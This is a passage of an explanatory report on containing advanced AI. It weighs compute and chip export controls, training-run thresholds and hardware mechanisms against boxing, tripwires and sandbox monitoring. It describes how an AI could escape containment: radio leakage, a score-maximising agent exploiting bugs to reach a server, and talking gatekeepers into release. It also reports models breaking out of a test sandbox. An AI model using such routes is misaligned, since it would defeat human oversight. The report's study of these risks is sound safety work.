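# Containing advanced AI: restricting hardware and training data versus monitoring physical activity and network access

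## Two ways to contain an AI system

In AI safety, containment means stopping an AI system from causing harm by limiting what it can do or reach, whatever its goals. The other main approach is alignment, in which developers try to build a system that uses its abilities as people intend. Containment is for cases where alignment has failed, or where nobody can tell whether it has succeeded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026), which had more than 100 expert contributors, concludes that current techniques for managing AI risk are improving but insufficient.

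An AI model is mostly a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, computers process examples and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve the model's outputs. Inference is running the finished model to turn a question or task into an output. Both stages need compute, the computing power that specialised chips supply. A training run is usually measured by its total number of floating point operations (FLOP), each of which is one step of arithmetic. Training produces a file of weights, and anyone with a copy can run the model. A model is open-weight if its developer posts this file for anyone to download.

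One way to contain an AI system is input restriction, which limits the chips or data used to build or run it. The other is monitoring, in which people or machines observe a system, or the site where it runs, and act on what they find. Monitoring can cover the electricity a data centre draws, the physical steps someone would have to take to turn an AI's plan into a weapon, or the traffic that leaves a computer network. In practice, limits on network access go together with monitoring, because the equipment that inspects traffic can also block it.

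### Bostrom's four methods

Both ideas predate the AI systems they are now applied to. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked how the makers of an AI far more capable than any human could keep it from acting against them. He treated this as a new form of an old economic problem. Someone who hires an agent to find a house cannot see how many houses the agent visited, and the agent cares more about the fee than about finding the right house. A developer has the same problem with an AI, which may also be much cleverer than the developer. One remedy is to shape the AI's goals. The other is what Bostrom called capability control, which consists of boxing, incentives, stunting and tripwires. He thought at least some controls had to be in place before an AI became superintelligent, because it might be too late to impose any afterwards.

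Incentive methods arrange the AI's surroundings so that it gains more by cooperating. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) quotes the most detailed version in its account of the chapter. In this version, the AI wants tokens, which are secret strings of numbers that its operators hand over one at a time. The first token brings 99% of the maximum satisfaction the AI can ever get, the second brings 99% of what is left, and so on. Suppose misbehaviour carries at least a 2% risk of forfeiting the next token, cooperation carries less than a 1% risk, and forfeiting one token means getting no more. Cooperation is then worth more than 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 of the maximum, while misbehaviour is worth at most 0.98, even if success brings the AI every remaining token. The AI therefore cooperates, though the advantage may be only one ten-thousandth of the maximum. Bostrom doubted that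 this would work, partly because the AI might come to distrust the people who keep the tokens and take its own precautions. The scheme also depends entirely on what the AI wants, which makes it closer to alignment than to containment.

Stunting weakens the AI itself. Its makers run it on slow hardware, give it little memory, or restrict the information it can process. Input restriction grew out of this approach. Controls on chip sales extend the slow-hardware idea to whole companies and countries, and removing dangerous material from training data extends the idea of restricting information. The examples in IEET's account handicap an AI that already exists, whereas most current proposals try to keep a dangerous ability from forming.

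Bostrom acknowledges that there may be no right amount of stunting, because an AI weak enough to be safe may be just another piece of dumb software, and one strong enough to be useful may be able to overcome its handicap. Restricting information has the further problem that even a narrow set of facts, such as facts about peptide chemistry, can carry clues about much else. A very capable reasoner might work out a good deal from them, or from no data at all.

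The strength of this argument depends on whether an AI's abilities rise and fall together. *Superintelligence 13*, a post for an online reading group on the book, raises the question of whether an AI with many separate abilities at different levels would be easier or harder to stunt by the right amount. If abilities can vary separately, a developer could in principle make a model that is ignorant of virology but very good at writing software. Bostrom's dilemma would then apply within each field of knowledge, and removing one dangerous field might make the model only slightly less useful. Experiments can now settle this, which they could not do in 2014.

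Boxing limits an AI's contact with the world without reducing its abilities. IEET describes two versions. Physical boxing puts the machine in a closed space without robot arms or anything else it could act with. The AI might still send signals out of a sealed room by moving electrons inside its processor to generate radio waves, so the builders would need a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio. Informational boxing restricts what passes in and out. At the extreme, people type questions and the AI may answer only yes or no. Present-day limits on network access descend from informational boxing, including a ban on internet access for test systems and a proposal to cap how much data can leave a data centre in a day.

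Boxing has a similar problem to stunting. An AI that nobody can hear from is useless. A useful system must produce output that somebody acts on, and that person becomes a route by which the AI affects the world. This is why Bostrom thought perfect isolation virtually impossible. Two years earlier, *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) had found considerable challenges even with an "Oracle AI" that only answers questions, which looks like the most favourable case.

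Tripwires are mechanisms that detect a breach or a warning sign and shut the project down. Bostrom described three kinds:

- Behavioural tripwires surround a boxed AI with detectors that react to any attempt to get out, such as a radio transmission.
- Ability tripwires are regular tests. If the AI shows an unexpected skill, improves too fast or comes close to a set level, the developers stop it.
- Content tripwires watch the AI's internal processing for suspicious changes, for example in how it represents its final goals.

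Today's monitoring uses versions of all three kinds of tripwire, and alarms on network traffic and physical sites descend directly from the behavioural kind. Bostrom saw two weaknesses in tripwires. A capable AI might get round one in a way its designers had not foreseen, and developers might lose patience with alarms that kept interrupting their work. The second weakness could make even a good detector useless, whether or not the AI is superintelligent.

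Engineers now tend to combine restrictions on an AI system with monitoring. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to hold an AI system. Bengio and colleagues define sandboxing as restricting a system's ability to affect the outside world, for instance by limiting its internet access or the files it may touch. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) also requires monitoring, a means of intervention and a way to capture evidence, so an unmonitored environment could count as a sandbox only under the first definition.

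### What a test container needs

*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) turned the general idea into a specification for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. The paper considers an ordinary situation in which a research team wants to test a system it has built but does not fully understand.

A hypothetical system trained only to get a high score at Super Mario Brothers illustrates the danger. It explores the game thoroughly and finds bugs, which it treats as part of how its world works. Human players have used such bugs to run their own code inside the game, and the system can do the same to set its score to 2<sup>31</sup> − 1, the largest number that fits in the game's score field. But some test software converts the score to a wider number format before passing it on, so a higher score may be possible.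 The system looks for flaws in the software that runs the game and finds one that lets it run code on the server, where it might discover the internet and other copies of the game with lower scores. Nobody gave it a hostile goal. Testing is the main way to learn whether a system would behave like this, but the test itself might trigger the behavior.

A container that makes such tests safe and their results trustworthy has to do six things:

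- Block unintended channels in and out. The internet is the obvious one. Others are radio interference, deleted files that linger on a disk, and information left over from one test to the next.
- Protect logs and debugging data, so that a developer who inspects the system sees the computation actually taking place and not a version arranged for the inspection.
- Provide reliable tripwires, which the system can neither remove nor study in detail.
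- Make runs reproducible, so that the same inputs and the same random seed give the same behaviour and developers can replay anything odd.
- Allow a secure reset that returns the hardware to a clean state. In particular, the system must never be able to rewrite firmware, the low-level software stored in the hardware itself.
- Keep tests that run at the same time, or on the same machine, from passing information to each other.

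Half of these requirements concern what the developers can observe rather than what the system can reach. Babcock and colleagues therefore considered it insufficient to "air-gap" a computer, meaning to cut its physical connections to other networks. An air gap removes some channels but does not protect the test data or the hardware. It also tends to weaken over time, because developers make unofficial connections to get around technical problems.

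In 2016 no available software met all six requirements. Operating-system sandboxes and virtual machines (simulated computers that run inside real ones) helped, but researchers were still finding security holes in both. Babcock and colleagues therefore proposed several layers of containment, so that a system that broke through one would meet another, with intrusion detectors to alert the developers before it got further. They were also wary of the people involved. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had played the part of a boxed AI in conversations with volunteers and talked some of them into letting him out, although they had money at stake, and others had repeated the result. A few role-plays between humans are weak evidence about machines, but they do show that a gatekeeper may give in despite having a reason to refuse.

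The paper also classifies containers by how much they hinder work with the system. A container is light if using it is about as much trouble as using a software library, medium if it noticeably slows the system or its development, and heavy if it severely limits what the system can do. Restricting an AI to a few multiple-choice answers is heavy containment, which would deal with the persuasion problem but leave developers with a system that is hard to study and not much use. Babcock and colleagues thought nothing beyond light containment was necessary for the research of 2016 or likely to be adopted. They saw a significant risk if an AGI could find new security vulnerabilities by itself. Bengio and colleagues have since reported that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools and little human oversight, can find previously unknown software flaws.

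### One system, or all of them

A test container protects against one system held by one organisation. OpenAI used one in July 2026 to test its models' hacking skills in a sandbox with limited internet access. The German broadcaster DW reported that the models got out and broke into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models.

At the larger scale, containment covers every dangerous system that anyone might build. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, warns in its *Summary* (2026) that if anyone, anywhere builds a superhuman AI with present methods, the most likely outcome is catastrophe. Four members of its staff have drafted a treaty to prevent this. The treaty, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would halt the advance of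 dangerous capabilities worldwide while keeping current, safe applications available. According to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, the draft bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a trillion trillion operations. Developers would have to declare runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and get approval in advance, and an international body could monitor and pause those runs.

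A method that works at one of these scales can fail at the other. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, points out that one company's secure sandbox may be of limited benefit if another group later builds a similar AI and deliberately releases it. He suggests several possible motives. A business might fear losing to competitors whose AI has more freedom to act. Researchers might be confident, rightly or wrongly, that their system is safe, or believe that confining it is immoral. People facing death or defeat in a war might accept a terrible risk for a small chance of rescue. A better sandbox at the first company would not remove any of these motives, nor would it contain a model whose weights are already public. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risk from public weights as spreading internationally and irreversibly, and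 notes that users can remove the safeguards fairly easily.

Restricting training is also insufficient on its own, because even a perfectly enforced worldwide cap leaves existing models in operation. A company that runs one of these models as an agent with access to its files and network is no safer from that agent than it was before the cap, so it still needs to sandbox the agent or have someone monitor it.

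*Superintelligence 13* concludes from the gap between the scales that boxing, stunting and tripwires mostly delay the problem, and that a developer who uses them may be overtaken by one who does not. The post also suggests that this may be too pessimistic, since a contained AI could be almost as useful as a trustworthy one, or could at least help its makers reach a more stable situation. Much then depends on how far containment sets back the developers who adopt it and on whether their rivals adopt it too.

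Restricting an AI system's hardware and training data gives up some useful capability and requires control over chips and data that many parties want. Monitoring its physical activity and network access keeps that capability but relies on someone noticing a danger and stopping it in time. The dispute is over which approach is more workable as the main defence, both for an organisation with a powerful system on its own computers and for a world in which many organisations could build one.

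## Limiting chips and the size of training runs

A developer needs three technical inputs to make an AI model: data, algorithms and compute. The first two are information, which people can copy and send anywhere with little effort. Compute comes from machines that somebody has to manufacture, ship, house and power. Proposals to restrict AI across a country or the whole world therefore usually start with chips.

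### Why compute is the usual target

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for limiting chips and the size of training runs. It argues that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that its supply chain is extremely concentrated.

Leading AI projects are detectable because they are so big. xAI's cluster in Memphis had about 100,000 chips, according to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The H100, the Nvidia chip that most estimates use as a unit, draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw up to 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. A building that draws that much power is much harder to hide than a cluster of a hundred chips.

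A seller can keep a chip from a buyer by refusing to ship it, but model weights are harder to withhold because a single leaked copy can supply everyone. US export policy has come to follow this distinction. In January 2025 the government created an export category for certain model weights, and in May it announced that it would not enforce the rule. In November 2026 it abolished the category while tightening the controls on chips, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in its client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Cloud rental makes chips harder to withhold, because a customer can use a chip abroad without possessing it.

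Compute can be measured because each chip has a known top speed. Multiplying that speed by the number of chips and the hours they run gives an upper limit on the training they could have done. US export rules rate chips by "total processing performance" (TPP), which is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. Nobody has a comparable unit for the quality of a dataset or an algorithm. But compute doesn't measure how dangerous a model is, and Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that small, specialised models could also pose major risks.

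A few companies dominate the supply chain for advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. A few governments acting together could therefore control nearly all new supply, at least until China can make competitive chips in large numbers.

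Because of these properties, chips can be compared to uranium, and Sastry and colleagues devote an appendix to the comparison. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes "compute security", in which governments would track high-end chips much as they track fissile material and use features in the chips' firmware to keep them with approved users. But controls on chips restrict far more legitimate activity than controls on uranium, because few businesses want enriched uranium, while many industries use AI chips for ordinary commercial work.

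### Controlling who may buy or rent chips

The largest real trial of chip controls began in October 2022, when the US Commerce Department started to restrict exports of advanced chips to China. The trial shows how well a government can keep chips from a rich and determined buyer. It tests only part of what containment would require, because the controls are meant to keep a rival behind and don't limit what American developers train.

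The US government has changed its policy on AI chip sales to China several times. In April 2025 it blocked the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. It allowed the H20 again in July and approved the much stronger H200 in December, as the Hudson Institute recounts. Licensing of H200 sales followed in January 2026. The H200 is a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips but still suits large-scale training. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) estimates that it is about six times as powerful as the H20, previously the best chip that Chinese firms could legally buy.

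In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of US export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). Kessler had been pressing staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Much of the resistance came from Beijing. China let the first deliveries through in August, but most of each company's allowance of up to 100,000 chips had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

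Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle. At roughly $31,000 each, about the price of an H100 in 2025, that would be fewer than 80,000 chips. China had already been refusing most deliveries. A Georgetown researcher quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) attributed the refusals to Beijing's wish to create demand for Chinese chips.

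#### Cloud rental

Chinese companies could rent the chips they could not buy, because the controls mostly governed where a chip went and did much less to restrict who used it there. In June 2026 two members of Congress introduced a Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department (IANS, 2026, *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*). By August the department was mapping how Chinese firms rented Nvidia chips overseas, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*).

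A rule followed on 19 November. Its stated purpose, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions. An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the main terms:

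- Compute is significant above a total of 12 million TPP, and data centres that share work over a network count as one.
- A data centre that already provides this much has 90 days to get a licence.
- Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence, with an exemption for qualifying companies that have US headquarters.

Twelve million TPP is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Running at half their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, they could complete a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about two weeks. That is the largest run that MIRI's draft treaty would allow anyone. So the rule is a serious obstacle for a company trying to match the leading American labs, but it permits a lot of computing power by the treaty's standard.

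The rule also leaves out data centres inside the United States. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports a think-tank estimate that they provide about 13% of China's remote access to American chips. Most of that share is thought to be ByteDance renting the equivalent of about 60,000 top Blackwell chips by the end of 2026, with a range of 10,000 to 200,000. Some of those chips may serve TikTok's American business rather than a Chinese AI lab. Rental inside the US may have stayed small because American intelligence agencies can watch it more easily. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November, told a Senate committee on 3 December that there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them.

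#### Smuggling

The most careful estimate of chip smuggling to China is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Indictments and press investigations alone suggest that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted there by the end of 2025. Allowing for undetected smuggling, Epoch AI estimates a median of 660,000, with a 90% confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the compute in China. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would account for more of China's compute than legal imports and domestic production combined.

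Customs records also suggest that chips are being smuggled to China through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. The gap could have an innocent cause, but it fits what investigators have found elsewhere. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traces restricted chips to China through university purchases, shipments via Southeast Asia and an importer that handled $4.6 billion of chips.

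Enforcement has been weak for reasons that have little to do with detection. Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, is suspected of channelling at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to China. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* recounts that the Commerce Department reportedly paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted it, and put off blacklisting Megaspeed for months. The department acted on 23 November, after leaks caused a scandal.

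#### The position at the end of 2026

Export controls have made advanced chips scarcer in China without cutting off the supply. Every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on export-banned Blackwell chips, according to Technopolis News, although some of that training may have taken place abroad. An earlier count by CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, also points to dependence on foreign hardware, with only two of the 22 notable models developed exclusively in China by 2025 having been trained on Chinese chips.

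A chip shortage may not prevent any particular training run. CSIS argues that China, despite having far fewer chips than the United States overall, has enough to match the scale of a leading American run by concentrating them. CSIS expects this to become harder by 2030 if a single frontier model needs millions of chips by then.

Rhodium Group estimates that closing the rental and smuggling routes and ending H200 licences would double the American lead over China in compute in 2027, from six times to twelve. After that, the lead depends heavily on how fast Chinese chip production grows. By 2030, these strict controls would leave a lead of 17 times with slow growth and five times with fast growth. Under a more permissive policy, the lead would be three times with fast growth and five times with slow growth, the same as under strict controls with fast growth.

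Congress is moving towards the stricter policy. The House's annual defence bill now includes the AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts, which would limit exports of chips and of the machines that make them. Bloomberg expected the bill to pass within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). Smugglers will probably adapt. Konstantin Pilz, who co-wrote the estimates of remote access, told Rogelberg that smugglers would have to move from Southeast Asia to Japan, Taiwan and Europe.

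### Capping the size of a training run

An export control applies to buyers. A compute threshold applies to the training run itself, whoever carries it out. To use one, a regulator has to be able to estimate a run's compute, and the usual formula is

C = 6ND

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the weights) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a word or a piece of one. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations. The total is six for each parameter and token.

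DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model released in December 2024, makes a good example. Its developer reported 14.8 trillion training tokens and 671 billion parameters, but the model uses only 37 billion parameters for any one token. The formula needs the smaller number:

6 × (37 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (14.8 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

Scher and colleagues list DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built from V3 with further training, at about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Putting all 671 billion parameters into the formula would give an answer 18 times too high, so a law that sets a threshold has to specify how to count. It also has to cover training that does not fit the formula well, such as reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many attempts at a problem and learns from the successful ones.

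Existing laws use thresholds to trigger extra duties. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies above 10<sup>26</sup>. Neither law forbids a larger run. The draft treaty would forbid runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which it calls the Strict Threshold, and require approval for those above 10<sup>22</sup>, the Monitored Threshold. In his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposed much higher caps of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP for training and 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second for running a model. The second figure is the peak 8-bit speed of about 50,000 H100s.

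The table shows what the training limits mean in practice. The figures are based on 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, and H100s running at half their peak 8-bit speed.

| Training compute | Proposed rule | Largest model | H100s needed to finish in 100 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Approval needed above this (Scher and colleagues) | 9 billion parameters | 1 or 2 |
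| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Ban above this (Scher and colleagues) | 90 billion parameters | about 120 |
| 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | Ban above this (Aguirre) | 2.9 trillion parameters | about 120,000 |

The limits in the two bans differ by a factor of a thousand, partly because the proposals have different aims. Aguirre wants to prevent autonomous, superhuman AI while still allowing powerful tools. Scher and colleagues note that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. They also expect that by the time a treaty takes effect, better algorithms and data will let a training run of any given size produce a more capable model.

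The threshold is low enough to rule out some models already available for public download in 2025. DeepSeek-R1 was about four times over the limit, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times. People could keep using both, but no one could train a new model at that scale.

#### How the treaty would enforce its threshold

The treaty controls hardware because a regulator cannot see a training run directly. A coalition led by the United States and China would find existing chips using supply-chain records, mandatory reports, intelligence and data on power consumption. It would track new chips as they left the factory. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility, where inspectors would check what the chips were being used for.

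Under the table's assumptions, 16 H100s would take about two years to reach the Strict Threshold, so the hardware limit is a reasonable way to enforce the ban as long as owners do not link several small clusters. The same 16 chips would reach the Monitored Threshold in about a week. A small unmonitored cluster could therefore do a training run between the two thresholds unseen, and enforcing the approval requirement for such runs would depend on honesty, informants and other intelligence.

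The smuggling figures show how hard the treaty's limits would be to enforce. A leak of 660,000 chips leaves a rival well behind in total compute, so an export control can tolerate it to some degree. But those chips would be enough for more than 5,000 simultaneous 100-day training runs of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP each. The treaty would have one great advantage over today's controls, because China would be a party to it and would have its own reasons to look for hidden chips. Even so, the parties would have to find clusters of a hundred or so chips, which lack the size that makes frontier projects detectable.

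Scher and colleagues also want the treaty to restrict research into better algorithms, since a fixed threshold allows more capable models as training becomes more efficient. They want the treaty to apply everywhere because they estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months.

### Limits built into the chip

Inspectors and customs officers are expensive and can be bribed, fooled or kept out. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature built into a chip that reports or limits how someone uses it. The simplest type reports the chip's location, while more ambitious designs would restrict what it can compute.

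#### Location reporting

Location reporting can work by timing a signal. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its circuits and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the signed reply arrives four milliseconds after the server sends the number, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away, and in practice closer, because signals in optical fibre are slower. Servers in several places can narrow down the location. A smuggler can make a chip look further away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it look nearer without extracting the key or moving the chip. If a chip does not reply, its location remains unknown and someone has to investigate.

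The Chip Security Act would require some form of location checking for chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a member of Congress who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could do location checking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for confirmation. As a co-sponsor, Foster is not neutral, but his claim is plausible because signed messages and timing are well-understood technology.

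The version of the bill that a House committee passed in March would let the Commerce Department choose between signals from the chip, site inspections and other methods. The requirement might not take effect until a year after enactment. Rehman, who has no legal background, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the inspections must be "periodic" but need not be a surprise, so an owner could move smuggled chips before the inspectors came. This seems a fair reading, although the department could choose a stricter method.

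#### Metering and licensing

A metered chip would count its operations and stop or slow down when it had used up an allowance. The owner would then need a new licence with the regulator's digital signature to continue. For large runs, the chip could require signatures from several parties, so that no company or government could authorise one alone. Sastry and colleagues list both remote enforcement and this kind of multiparty control as possible mechanisms.

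Chipmakers have sold processors with features that a paid licence unlocks, but using such licences to cap AI training is still a proposal. A meter that enforced the cap would have to distinguish training from inference, or it would also cut off people who were only running an approved model. Thieves and hostile states would want the keys that sign the licences, since whoever held them could authorise a banned run or perhaps shut down a country's data centres. The Chip Security Act's central requirement is to detect illegal diversion of chips, which would not by itself limit what a chip in an approved location could train.

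#### Limits on links between chips

A large training run divides the work among thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange results. Inference usually needs only a small group of chips for each copy of the model. Manufacturers could therefore build groups of chips with fast internal links and very slow external ones. Customers could run existing models normally but would struggle to combine many groups for a large training run.

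The United States has already tried a mild version of this. Its October 2022 rules restricted chips that combined high computing speed with fast links. Nvidia responded with the H800, which kept most of the H100's computing speed but had less than half its link speed. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, using software its engineers had written to make the most of the slower links. By then the United States had dropped the link-speed test and banned the H800 as well. DeepSeek's experience shows that halving link speed is not enough to stop a capable team. A far tighter limit might work better, but it would also hurt inference for very large models, which have to run across many chips.

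#### Flexible guarantees

A fixed limit may become too strict or too loose within a few years. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose putting a second processor beside the AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure. The second processor would monitor the AI chip and enforce rules the parties had agreed on, such as a limit on training compute. The parties could update the rules later without replacing the hardware. Since the design would be open to inspection, a country could check that the second processor did only what it was supposed to do.

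This mechanism is the most attractive in theory but the furthest from use. It requires an enclosure that can resist tampering by a state that has the chip, a good laboratory and years to work on it. The draft treaty does not assume that such an enclosure exists yet. Scher and colleagues would first give inspectors continuous physical access to chips, while the coalition develops tamper-resistant mechanisms that could later reduce the number of inspections. Most chips already in service would lack these new features unless a firmware update could add them.

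### What the limits would cost

The most obvious drawback of these limits is losing the good that more capable AI would have done. Scher and colleagues concede this, and also that their treaty would give up the American lead in AI and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They reply that they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable. Someone who thinks the risk is far lower, or who expects alignment to go well, has little reason to accept the trade. The benefits at stake have also grown since they wrote in 2025, because AI now solves major open problems in mathematics and does much scientific work.

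Export controls have a smaller but more immediate cost. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion over the next year, according to Technopolis News. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* criticised the January 2025 rule for the harm it would do to third countries such as Malaysia, India and the United Arab Emirates, which had built their AI plans around access to compute. It warned that they might turn to a rival set of chips and open models led by China. The United States has now rescinded that rule, but Malaysia is among the five countries with new licence requirements.

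Huang has also long argued that selling to China keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology. China's reluctance to take the H200 counts against this, because Beijing favored its own industry even when Washington was willing to sell. His supporters can answer that Beijing had learned from years of controls not to rely on American supply. Both points may be right, in which case relaxing the controls now would not bring the dependence back.

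Checking workloads could expose trade secrets or personal data, while a location signal reveals little about what a customer is computing. Sastry and colleagues recommend that governments exempt small-scale and non-AI computing and develop ways to verify a workload without revealing its contents. The exemption is easiest to keep when the threshold is high. A limit of 16 H100s would also cover university departments and small companies that have no prospect of building a frontier model.

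The same controls would concentrate power in whoever granted the permissions. The draft treaty's executive council would begin with only the United States and China as members. Scher and colleagues accept that this creates some authoritarian risk but believe the present race creates more. Sastry and colleagues propose procedural safeguards and regular reviews, and would reserve compute controls for risks serious enough to justify acting before any harm has occurred. The H200 and Megaspeed episodes suggest that such safeguards would be needed, because a small number of officials had wide discretion over who got chips, and a large company with an interest in their decisions had ready access to those officials.

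## Why compute limits weaken over time

A cap on training compute that rules out dangerous models today may allow them within a few years, even if everyone obeys it, because better methods and data keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of ability.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines this and other ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Barnett works at MIRI and helped draft its treaty, and the paper bases its picture of restraint on that treaty's rules. It defines a "catastrophically dangerous" model broadly, as one that could do catastrophic harm directly, could substantially help someone build one that could, or could be modified to do either. A model that is harmless in itself but very good at AI research would count.

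### How long a threshold lasts

Suppose a dangerous model currently needs R times the permitted compute, and the compute needed for the same ability falls by a factor of g every year. After t years the model needs R/g<sup>t</sup> times the permitted compute. The limit fails when that number reaches 1, so g<sup>t</sup> = R and

t = ln R / ln g

If a dangerous model would take 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, R is 100 under the treaty's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. For comparison, Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, quotes an estimate of 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-5. Barnett gives a range of 3 to 60 for g, so the limit would last about 4.2 years at the low end of that range and 1.1 years at the high end.

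Lowering the cap tenfold adds only ln 10 / ln g years of delay, which is 2.1 years at g = 3 and about seven months at g = 60.

### Why the estimates differ so much

The figure of 3 comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues. It covers language models from 2012 to 2023 and considers only pre-training, the main stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The figure of 60 comes from Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers 2023 to 2025 and includes gains from later stages of training.

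Aaron Scher, the treaty's lead author, grouped models by their score on an index of ten benchmarks. At each score level, Scher fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. The estimated yearly reduction in the compute needed ranged from about 2 times at one level to about 30,000 times at another. The average is roughly 60 using Scher's subjective weights, and the median is 16. Scher's best guess is 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. The top of Barnett's range is therefore the weighted average, the higher of two summaries of the same noisy data, and Scher treats it as neither a best guess nor an upper bound.

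The noise comes from having very few models at each level. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used a similar method to check its main results and warns that the method can go badly wrong. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. A naive calculation treats this as a fivefold efficiency gain every month, which compounds to a factor of 5<sup>12</sup>, or about 244 million, in a year.

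Scher also measured a different rate, which is how fast others catch up with a level of ability that somebody has already reached. Catching up is easier than getting there first, partly because of distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Anson Ho points out in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that distillation can't take a model beyond the best one that already exists. If a treaty's cap works, nobody has yet built the dangerous model, so there is nothing to distil it from. The catch-up rate is suitable for estimating how soon others could copy a dangerous model, but it probably overstates how quickly a world under a cap would produce the first one.

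#### Progress that depends on growing compute

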